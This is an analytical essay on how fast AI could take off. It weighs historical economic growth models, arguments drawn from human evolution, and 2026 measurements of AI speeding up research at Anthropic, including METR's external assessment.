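The year 2020 in the table of modes is the midpoint of the 430-year switch, when the industrial part of the economy overtakes the rest. It is not the year when output should have started to double every 6.3 years. According to the formula, the doubling time should have been about 12.5 years in 2020 and would not fall to seven years until about 2230.

Actual growth was slower. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, notes that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

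| | Growth from 2000 to 2019 | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 6.3 years | 8-fold | 11.6% |
| Hanson's CES fit | 2.7-fold | 5.4% |
| Hanson's sum of four exponentials | about 2.4-fold | about 4.6% |
| Actual | 2-fold | 3.7% |

The CES fit was not wildly wrong about the total, but growth did not keep speeding up as the fit implied. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson still thought the economy was "slowly approaching" a six-year doubling time, but two decades later there is no sign of this.

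Hanson had tried a similar test on older data, fitting the models only to figures up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version, which Hanson preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put the midpoint of the switch to industry at about 2060. Its estimate of the new doubling time, 6.4 years, hardly differed from the estimate that included later data, and Hanson concluded that the model predicted growth rates better than dates. But the economy has never grown at that rate for long, so this agreement shows only that the formula gives a consistent answer.

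World output doubled about every 19 years on average, both in the twentieth century and between 2000 and 2019. If that is the real rate of the industrial mode, industry was a 48-fold speed-up over farming rather than a 144-fold one. Dividing 19 years by the three speed-ups gives a doubling time for the next mode of four weeks to five months.

One problem is that a world total combines countries at different stages. Industry spread to them over two centuries, starting with Britain, where growth itself picked up slowly. A single formula represents all of this as one very gradual switch.

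### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see no separate modes, only a growth rate that rises with the size of the economy. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 2,000 years of population estimates. In Roodman's notation, it is:

growth rate = s × yᴮ

Here y is the size of the population or economy, s is a constant, and B determines how strongly growth depends on size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, each doubling takes 2⁻ᴮ times as long as the one before, so the doubling times add up to a finite total and y becomes infinite on a particular date. Von Foerster's date was Friday, November 13, 2026, but population growth has been slowing for about half a century. Hanson's own curve of this kind reached infinity in 2004 and fitted the data much worse than the growth modes, with an average error of 10%.

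The curve has a plausible mechanism behind it. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the land feed more people, and those people have further ideas. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built this into a model and estimated B at 1.22 for population up to 1960. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found that growth had risen roughly in proportion to the size of the economy, which corresponds to a B of about 1.

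Roodman fitted the curve to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. Earlier researchers had mostly fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as error. Roodman's model includes random shocks that carry forward, so an epidemic in one century affects output in the next. He estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output takes 68% as long as the last. In the fitted model, the median date for output to become infinite is 2047, and the estimated chance that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

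Roodman doesn't believe that output will become infinite, because the laws of physics rule it out. He suggests taking the result as a sign that output is heading for a great increase, most likely caused by AI, or as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look. A number like 10⁶⁹ measures confidence within the model and leaves out the possibility that the model is wrong. If the world economy had followed a smooth curve with a B of 0.55 that ends in 2047, it would have been growing by about 6.5% a year in 2019, well above the actual rate.

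Christiano makes the same case in *Hyperbolic growth* with a list of doubling times. Starting from AD 1, successive doublings of world output took about 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15 and 20 years, and the latest has taken more than 20. Christiano guessed that growth would eventually accelerate again, with doublings taking 10 years, then 5, 2, 1 and half a year, though the speed-up might start in 2025, 2045 or 2075.

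A continuous curve gives more warning than a new growth mode, because every fast doubling follows one that was only somewhat slower. As long as B is 2 or less, the takeoff is slow in Christiano's sense. But the final stage still takes only a few years. With Roodman's value of B, the curve reaches infinity about three years after output starts to double in a year, and about three months after it starts to double in a month. In Christiano's list of future doublings, the half-year doubling ends only three and a half years after the five-year one. Physical limits would stop growth at some point, but the historical data don't show when.

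### Early output figures are mostly guesses

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little evidence that growth has accelerated steadily. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he found almost nothing to show that this continued an older trend, and thought a one-off change fitted at least as well. Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. The better-grounded archaeological data were, if anything, slightly at odds with steady acceleration.

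What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the method behind all six of the main population datasets it covers "educated guess-work". The datasets often agree, but Roodman points out that this is partly because authors copied or adjusted earlier figures. He uses error ranges of 1% for 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for AD 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC.

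An error well within those ranges can change the whole pattern. DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth* gives a world population of 5 million in 5000 BC, 50 million in 1000 BC, 170 million in AD 1, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. The middle column below shows the doubling times these figures imply. The last column shows what the doubling times would be if the true figure for AD 1 were a third lower.

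| Period | Doubling time from DeLong's figures | With a third fewer people in AD 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5000–1000 BC | 1,200 years | 1,200 years |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 570 years | 850 years |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,560 years | 820 years |
| 1000–1500 | 730 years | 730 years |
| 1500–1800 | 280 years | 280 years |

Growth in the middle column speeds up, slows to less than half its earlier rate for a thousand years, and speeds up again, while growth in the last column accelerates throughout. Whether these figures look like irregular growth or a smooth curve therefore depends on a single uncertain number.

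The figures for hunter-gatherers are worse. Hanson used an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BC. Roodman checked the calculation behind it, which multiplies 34.5 million square kilometres by 0.28 people per square kilometre. That makes 9.65 million people, and Kenneth Weiss, who made the estimate, readily assumed that his paper contained a mistake. Hanson's earliest figure, about ten thousand people in 2 million BC, comes from genetic evidence about how many ancestors people alive today had then, so the total population could have been much larger.

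Estimating output also requires guessing income. Roodman assumes that people lived on $400 a year until 10,000 BC. From then until 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population between the few dates with estimates. As a result, his series shows income per person falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became better off after the Black Death killed so many of them. DeLong also derived early incomes from population growth. A curve fitted to such a series partly reflects its compiler's assumptions. AI Impacts found two apparent precedents for abrupt growth before 3000 BC, and both depend on the same kind of data.

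In his reply to Garfinkel's post, Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to use, but argued that this weakens the case for separate jumps as much as the case for a smooth curve. A model with three growth modes has more parameters to adjust, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. The belief in two great revolutions also rests partly on the same guesswork. After 1500, where the data are best, growth seems to have accelerated continuously.

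The last point is weak, because a single change spread over three centuries would also appear as continuous acceleration while it was under way, and distinct growth modes need some transition between them. The argument about parameters is sound, but it only helps to decide which model to prefer before looking at the data, and these data can do little to change that preference. Someone who starts out thinking that farming and industry were two distinct breaks, or that growth was one long acceleration, can therefore go on thinking so.

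Cold Takes argues that the choice between Hanson's jumps and Roodman's curve matters less than it seems, because both lead to explosive growth within a century or so. This is true of those two models, but not of Garfinkel's alternative, in which growth rose once for reasons particular to industry. Cold Takes also concedes that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern. If they don't, earlier jumps show that growth can speed up greatly, but give little basis for predicting when the next jump will come or how large it will be.

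### The slowdown since the 1960s

A reader of *Hyperbolic growth* objected that growth may already have peaked. The world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and about 3.5% when the reader wrote, although it had doubled three times in between. Before then, growth had always sped up within three doublings, apart from brief fluctuations. The slowdown fits poorly with both kinds of model, since Hanson's CES fit and Roodman's curve each required growth to rise after 2000.

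Christiano thinks that forty years of slower growth is a long time, but that assuming it will continue indefinitely is at least as speculative as expecting the older trend to resume. Open Philanthropy notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the one that came with the European Enlightenment. But Christiano also recommends measuring history in doublings rather than years, and by that measure the slowdown is not short, since it covers the last two of the ten intervals on the list.

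A better reply explains why growth stopped accelerating. Open Philanthropy notes that from about 1880, people began to have fewer children as they became richer. More output no longer led to more people, which broke the loop from people to ideas to output and back to people. On this theory, growth should stop accelerating soon afterwards, and its rate has been roughly constant since about 1900. AI could restore the loop if companies could spend extra output on more machines that do research, since falling birth rates wouldn't limit the number of machines.

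This explains the slowdown well, but it also means that the curve stopped describing the economy more than a century ago. A forecast of renewed acceleration depends on whether AI can take over the role people played in the loop. The pace would depend on how quickly companies can build more AI systems and how much harder each new idea is to find than the last, and population estimates for 5000 BC don't help predict either.

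## The argument from human evolution to the pace of AI

Both sides of the takeoff debate appeal to human evolution, the only case of a lineage going from an ape's abilities to building computers. It took millions of years, so nobody cites it as a change that happened in days. The two sides disagree about whether it shows that a modest improvement in a mind can bring an enormous gain in power, and whether AI would follow the same pattern.

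### How people came to differ from chimpanzees

A human brain has a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a chimpanzee's about 400. The human brain has roughly 86 billion nerve cells, compared with 28 billion in a chimpanzee's. The table gives approximate dates for the main changes and converts them into generations of 25 years.

| Change | Years ago | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| The human and chimpanzee lineages separated | 6 million | 240,000 |
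| *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres | 3 million | 120,000 |
| *Homo erectus*, an early human, had one of about 900 | 1 million | 40,000 |
| The first *Homo sapiens* had one of about 1,350 | 300,000 | 12,000 |
| Farming got under way | 10,000 | 400 |
| Britain began to industrialise | 250 | 10 |

The brain tripled in size over about 108,000 generations. It grew by an average of about eight cubic millimetres per generation, the volume of a cube two millimetres on each side.

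Apart from size, human and chimpanzee brains are much alike. Yudkowsky describes the human brain as a scaled-up chimpanzee brain with a larger prefrontal cortex (a front region important for planning) and many small adjustments. Their genomes are similar too. The stretches that line up are about 98.6% identical, according to *Evolution explains the differences between the human and chimpanzee genomes* (2025). That still leaves 44 million differences. Most of these probably have no effect on survival, but the percentage doesn't show how many matter to the brain.

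The great rise in human power came long after the brain reached its present size. By the time farming began, people had spread to every continent except Antarctica, which no other ape had come close to doing. But there were only a few million people, and 97% of the history of *Homo sapiens* to date had already passed.

### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

"Returns" here means how much ability a given amount of extra brain, computing power or design work adds. If returns fell steeply, an AI that redesigned itself would soon stop making large gains. Yudkowsky argues that human evolution shows no sign of steeply falling returns.

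His evidence on hardware is that the brain grew about fourfold, by his rounding, not a hundredfold. It also came to use more energy, now about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation had let an early human's brain do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking had been worth little, the best use of the saved energy would have been a smaller brain and, say, a stronger immune system. Brains grew instead, so better ways of thinking must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists see a similar effect in lighting, where people may spend more in total once lamps become more efficient.

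Yudkowsky puts the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* at 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* at 1.8 million, so the later step took less time rather than ten times as long. He admits that these markers are arbitrary, but thinks brain sizes and tools also suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress. He adds that if each advance had been much harder than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with humans, just as none of the millions of poisonous species is far more poisonous than the rest.

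The acceleration might only mean that selection for intelligence became stronger. Yudkowsky replies that selection can't make up for improvements that are worth very little. In a standard approximation, a mutation that raises an animal's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s* has a 2*s* chance of spreading to the whole population, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so in a population of *N*. For a population of 500,000, this gives:

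| Advantage of the mutation | Chance that it spreads | Generations it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 |

A mutation in the last row would need more than a third of the generations since the split from chimpanzees. If improvements to the brain had quickly become a hundred times less valuable, the brain would hardly have kept evolving. But the table measures offspring rather than intelligence. If early humans strongly preferred the cleverest mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large gain in offspring. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his argument.

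In outline, the argument runs as follows (here and below, italics mark the premise on which an argument turns):

- The human brain is a modestly enlarged chimpanzee brain that evolved in a few hundred thousand generations.
- People are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
- *Much of that power comes from better individual minds, through the kind of gain that can happen again.*
- Engineers can plan ahead, so improving minds should be no harder for them than it was for natural selection.
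- Therefore AI can go well beyond human ability without exponentially more computing power or research for each gain.

An AI would also have an advantage over people, because it could use its discoveries to improve itself and use each improvement to make the next. Farmers and scientists could never use their discoveries to enlarge their own brains or speed up their own neurons.

### Better minds or shared knowledge

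One objection is that people reached the Moon by pooling knowledge. Billions of people use skills that earlier generations worked out, and no single human brain could have invented electricity from nothing. If pooling knowledge accounts for most of the difference between humans and other animals, we can learn little from the human case about what a better individual mind can do. Learning to share knowledge may also be something a species gains only once.

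The dates support this objection. People had brains of modern size for about 290,000 years before farming, and their power has grown most in the last ten generations, when their brains barely changed. But Yudkowsky has a good answer to the stronger claim that individual minds don't matter. Chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. Human power needed both individual intelligence and the ability to share skills, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them.

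Yudkowsky also doubts that people are anywhere near the limit of sharing knowledge. A person can't copy a complete skill into someone else's head, while an AI could copy itself thousands of times. He concedes that the first 1% of sharing might be worth more than the other 99%, and that growth records alone can't settle this. His main reply is that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have crossed every important threshold already. That is plausible, but it leaves open where the next threshold is and how long it would take to cross.

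The narrower point about hardware holds up best. Human intelligence did not need a hundredfold larger brain, which counts against any theory that every gain requires exponentially more computing power. The evidence on design effort is weaker, because it comes from a single lineage and only the successful members of that lineage are here to study the evidence.

### Christiano's change of target

Paul Christiano replied in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that natural selection had not been favouring technology at all. He argued that a chimpanzee's survival depends on finding food, avoiding injury and getting along with other chimpanzees, and that being slightly better at science would hardly help it. There could therefore be simple changes that would make chimpanzees much better at science or culture but that selection had never favoured. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes this argument at length.

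Selection also works mainly through individuals. Shared knowledge is very valuable to a group over many generations, but a person who teaches somebody else may gain little. When conditions change and a skill starts to benefit individuals, selection for it can suddenly become strong. The skill may then improve abruptly even though survival improves smoothly. In a small example of how much the speed of evolution depends on what is being selected for, bacteria with little other food evolved the ability to eat citrate within 12 generations.

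Developers, by contrast, try to make AI useful all the time. Christiano's argument is therefore:

- For most of the history of apes, selection did not favour technology or shared culture for their own sake.
- When these began to pay, a rapid rise followed.
- *AI developers select for usefulness throughout, so they won't leave large and simple gains undiscovered for long.*
- Therefore the late human rise is little reason to expect a similar jump in the usefulness of AI.

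Christiano adds that how much human evolution should change anyone's mind depends on how likely his explanation seemed beforehand. Suppose that even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, there was a 50% chance that a change of target would produce a late jump like the human one. Seeing the jump can then at most double the odds that intelligence improves abruptly, because even if abrupt improvement made the jump certain, its probability would be 100% rather than 50%. If the chance was only 10%, the odds could rise up to tenfold.

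In their 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky replied that the change of target doesn't explain why the result was so general. Selection for making hand axes and outwitting other people produced brains that could also design nuclear power stations. Since this took relatively few additional genes in an ape, he argued, some small changes to a mind must make it capable in many fields at once. Developers who aim at usefulness might still find such a change late. The argument supports that possibility, but leaves open whether AI will first become very useful in other ways.

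Christiano's reply removes a reason to expect a sudden jump, but he still expected only years to pass between AI that could make the economy grow by 50% a year and AI that could double it in a year.

### Would simple changes have given chimpanzees culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo turned Christiano's reply into two questions. He asked whether simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or other animals, much better at accumulating culture, and put the chance at 50%. He also asked whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, and put the chance at 30%. He called both figures very rough.

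Ngo later explained that by a simple change he meant one that perhaps 100,000 years of moderate selection for early culture could produce. That is about 4,000 generations, a small part of the time since humans and chimpanzees split. If that much selection would have been enough, chimpanzees lack culture mainly because selection never favoured it. If not, early culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are nearly human, and the jump would come from the nature of intelligence itself.

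Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 40% chance that the main reason is that culture isn't useful to them, 45% that it would be useful but selection doesn't favour it directly, and 15% that it is too complex for them to acquire.

The case for the first explanation depends on how accurately animals copy one another. If each learner passes a skill on correctly with probability *p*, chains of learners have an average length of 1/(1 − *p*), the same formula that gave the number of neutrons in Fermi's unfinished pile. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the length from 10 to 20, and 99% makes it 100. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture far more useful. But some skills are much easier to copy than others, so a species might gain the ability to pass on one skill at a time, and its stock of culture would grow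 gradually.

Crossing such a threshold needn't lead to fast change either. Suppose every adult teaches two children, and the share who learn the skill properly rises from 49% to 51%. The number of people with the skill then goes from shrinking by 2% a generation to growing by 2%, which doubles it every 35 generations, or about 875 years.

The explanation closest to Christiano's is that culture needs cooperation. Speaking is useful only if someone listens, and listeners risk being deceived. Ngo finds this plausible because he can imagine a few thousand years of strong artificial selection giving chimpanzees useful cultural skills. But animals have evolved other kinds of cooperation, often starting among relatives. If early culture would have helped them even more, it is puzzling that it did not begin the same way.

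Christiano's reply holds only if the answer to both of Ngo's questions is yes. If the answers are independent, the chance of that is 15%. Ngo nevertheless moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because many other considerations bear on it.

The second question matters more because it concerns AI directly. Researchers largely gave up on neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about their limits, but the field later turned out to depend on these networks. Ngo points out that a missed idea can become more powerful in the meantime if it works better with more computing power and computing power keeps growing. Developers also train AI on whatever they can measure, which may not be what they want, so they could overlook something, as natural selection did. In Christiano's favour, a half-finished AI can still be useful at work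 because people can fill the gaps in its abilities, whereas an animal with a serious weakness dies.

### Pope's objection: learning that died with the learner

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) argues that it is a mistake to use human evolution to predict a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to many new fields. He thinks humans advanced because they found a way around an enormous waste, not because their brains suddenly became much better.

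Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because it passes on little besides its genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments, while natural selection makes one. Even if human culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what people learn, as Pope supposes, it would advance more than 100,000 times as fast as genes. The brain's ability to learn had improved gradually, but what brains learned could not build up until people started to pass it on.

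AI developers don't waste computing power on that scale. They put most of it into training one large model instead of running millions of tiny ones and deleting them. They do train each major model from scratch, but each uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together would have used only 11% as much as the newest, so reusing all that work would make little difference.

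The argument can be set out like this:

- Human power took off because culture preserved learning that had previously died with each animal.
- *AI training has no comparable store of learning that goes to waste.*
- Therefore human evolution provides no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly take off.

Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems did most of the research on AI, or if they gathered their own training data much faster than human scientists can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human transition and easier to study in advance.

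### What Pope's critics say

Animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts and fish for termites by watching their elders, and this kind of learning existed long before people did. If more of it would have brought such large gains, it is odd that selection did so little to increase it for millions of years. Perhaps something else, such as language or fire, first made learning from others worthwhile. The human talent for such learning may also be partly a result of culture, since selection would have favoured children who picked up their group's skills quickly. These doubts weaken Pope's explanation more than his advice. If nobody knows what set off the human rise, nobody can be sure that AI lacks it, but the human rise is also a poor model for predicting what AI will do.

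The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that the routes Pope leaves open closely resemble culture. AI systems that improve the training of later AI systems are doing what people do when they write textbooks for their children. If an AI could do a human researcher's job at high speed and in many copies, research might become orders of magnitude faster. Mowshowitz also points out that if human abilities had risen slowly and steadily over millions of years, people would have taken this as a sign that AI abilities would too, so the fast rise that was observed must be some evidence against a slow one for AI. This is logically correct, but it doesn't make the evidence strong.

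Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope's account of culture leaves out two thirds of it. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), Byrnes lists three ingredients of progress: producing and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building further ideas on those. Language models got the first by taking in humanity's written knowledge. But mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without any new data. Byrnes imagines a designer who made human brains, left them alone for 100,000 years, and came back to find that people with basically the same brains had nuclear weapons instead of stone tools.

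His argument amounts to this:

- Cultural progress needs people to judge ideas and build on the good ones, as well as pass them on.
- *An AI could learn to judge ideas well in fields where nothing outside it can check the answers.*
- Such an AI could keep extending its knowledge without waiting for people.
- Therefore AI may still have a transition ahead of it like the one that culture brought.

Pope answers in the comments under *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that an AI can teach itself whenever it is better at recognising good work than at producing it, but only up to the limit of its judgement. Byrnes thinks this underrates judgement, which people improve through practice even when nobody can tell them the right answer.

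When Byrnes wrote in January 2025, AI had not yet solved any long-standing mathematical conjecture on its own. It has since gone far beyond existing knowledge in mathematics. AI took a little over a year to go from the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad to solving a problem of the Millennium Prize kind, which was extremely fast but not a matter of days. Because computers can check mathematical proofs, this progress is weaker evidence about fields such as law or economics, where Byrnes's premise matters most.

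### Days or years

None of these arguments includes a timescale for AI. Anyone who wants one has to assume how evolutionary time corresponds to research time. A crude way is to suppose that takeoff will occupy the same share of AI's history, which is about 70 years long so far, as the 10,000 years since farming began occupy of the history before us. The result depends on where that history starts:

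| Starting point | Length of history | Share since farming began | Same share of 70 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first animals | 595 million years | 1 part in 59,500 | 10 hours |
| *Australopithecus* | 3 million years | 1 part in 300 | 12 weeks |
| The first *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years | 1 part in 30 | 2 years and 4 months |

There is no good reason to prefer one of these rows, so the comparison can't distinguish days from years.

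Most people in this debate expect the transition to take years, including some who think evolution is good evidence for a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz expects the path to vast superintelligence to take "a matter of years at most". Byrnes would bet on a transition more gradual than a single training run, and guesses that it will take a couple of years. Ngo thinks it would be more useful to compare both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts with Hanson's, in which AI only moves the economy to a faster rate of exponential growth.

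A takeoff of days would require very short feedback loops. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer them because an improvement of 0.1% an hour, if it could continue, would exceed a hundredfold improvement that took a year. The hourly improvements would compound to more than 6,000-fold in a year, but ability would still double only about every 29 days.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, went from no skill at board games to far beyond human ability in days by playing against itself. Byrnes cites this well-known case in the comments under Pope's essay. AlphaZero could learn this fast because a computer can play a game in moments and the rules determine who won. It also relied on learning methods and chips that had taken people years to develop, and it did not go on to design a better version of itself.

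Research on AI itself often has to wait for results. Another commenter there imagines a person who spends a week designing an experiment with a 50% chance of success, and an AI that takes an hour and has a 75% chance. Each experiment is a training run that lasts three weeks. The person averages one success every 56 days and the AI one every 28, so an AI that designs experiments 168 times as fast makes progress only twice as fast. It could do better by running many small experiments at once or by finding improvements that need no new training run. How much this would help depends on how AI research works, which researchers can now measure directly.

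## Measurements of AI progress while it is under way

AI has gone from no ability to far beyond human ability within days, but only at single tasks such as board games. Whether AI as a whole could do the same depends on how fast each generation of systems improves on the last, and on how much of the work of improving them AI does itself. Both have been measured since the summer of 2026.

### Three days of Go

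AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, started in 2017 with the rules of Go and random moves, and learned by playing millions of games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol the year before. After three days it beat that program by 100 games to none. DeepMind's best earlier program, Master, was stronger than the one that beat Lee, and a larger version of AlphaGo Zero needed about three weeks to overtake it.

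Yudkowsky took this as evidence for a fast takeoff. Hanson replied that Go is a narrow domain, and that success there shows little about a system that must be good at many things. The three days also cover only the training. DeepMind's first AlphaGo had beaten a professional player two years earlier, and people redesigned the program between versions.

Every large language model begins training as random numbers and can write working code a few months later. This is a takeoff within a single model, but the pace of an intelligence explosion depends on the time from one generation of models to the next.

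### Famous problems in mathematics

Mathematics changed more broadly in 2026. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial equations can be reversed by other polynomials. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to check but that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it.

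The first solution to a problem like the Millennium Prize problems followed in September. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another prize problem, and the other half was still open in late November. The same month, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was found with AI.

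For a mathematician who had spent years on one of these problems, the change came on a single day, but the ability behind it took longer to develop. AI systems had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, ten months before the Erdős result and about sixteen months before the one on the Riemann hypothesis. A finished model might find a proof in only hours or days, but that speed doesn't tell us how long the next improvement in models will take. The models also built on human work, and the five experts who accepted the Yang–Mills proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited that work.

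Progress in other kinds of discovery was uneven. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for changes of pace around January 2026, when the effects of AI might have started to show. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports a sharp acceleration in finding security flaws, some acceleration in mathematics, and no dramatic change in optimisations. It came out in August, before that autumn's results in mathematics, and it covers only public discoveries. The result for optimisations is the most relevant here, because AI companies improve their models partly by finding more efficient ways to do the same computation, though they could be doing much more of this in private.

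### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR sent staff to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out what was happening in private. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up its own development. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

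Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and measurements of how efficiently it trained models. METR also saw internal surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. However, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. A single test is of little use for tracking progress, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones pass nearly all of it. METR found that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

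| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

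The overall judgement concerns well-specified tasks, which a computer or another model can grade. METR was less sure how much faster AI was improving at messier work. The index could therefore exaggerate the improvement, but METR also saw signs that the index had sometimes understated AI's growing effect in the real world.

The lower figure of 1.4 is harder to interpret. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper, or that Anthropic tunes its models to tests less than other companies do. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had raised a similar possibility about the first jump in 2026, which came with a model called Claude Mythos. Anthropic had been behind on the index, Todd pointed out, and might have caught up. A company can only catch up once, so this explanation would become less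 convincing if the fast pace continued. That makes the unreleased models important evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, and adding the newest models raised the estimate.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

AI progress can speed up for reasons other than research done by AI. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that three of four measures of AI ability had sped up. The likely reason was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People had introduced this change in method, and the new models improved roughly two to three times as fast as earlier ones.

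METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. If we simply divide up the extra progress, 80% of the additional 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR stresses that the 80% is very uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the change. Todd had considered that explanation too, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor and was therefore probably a much larger model.

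At this stage, AI was mostly helping people. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers described "signs of life". This is far from Good's machine, which designs better machines by itself, but part of the feedback loop is already in place.

Employees thought that AI had made them much more than twice as productive, and in informal polls they estimated about 12 times for the best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and one person's speed-up is different from a whole company's.

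Both figures could be right. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and doesn't speed up the other 45%. A project that used to take 100 days then takes 45 days plus about five, or about half as long. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 45 days. The company can go much faster only if AI takes over some of the remaining 45%, which might include waiting for a training run or deciding which result to believe.

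Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argues that the increase still implies that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the argument.

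### What Anthropic kept secret

The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that people must therefore rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

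Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That risk is real, but it means outsiders are less likely to see the best evidence that AI research is speeding up, because that evidence is also the most useful to competitors.

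METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of Claude. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

How fast AI appears to be speeding up research can depend on what a company chooses to publish. Anthropic's earlier public risk report, from August, described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section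 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but think they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then.

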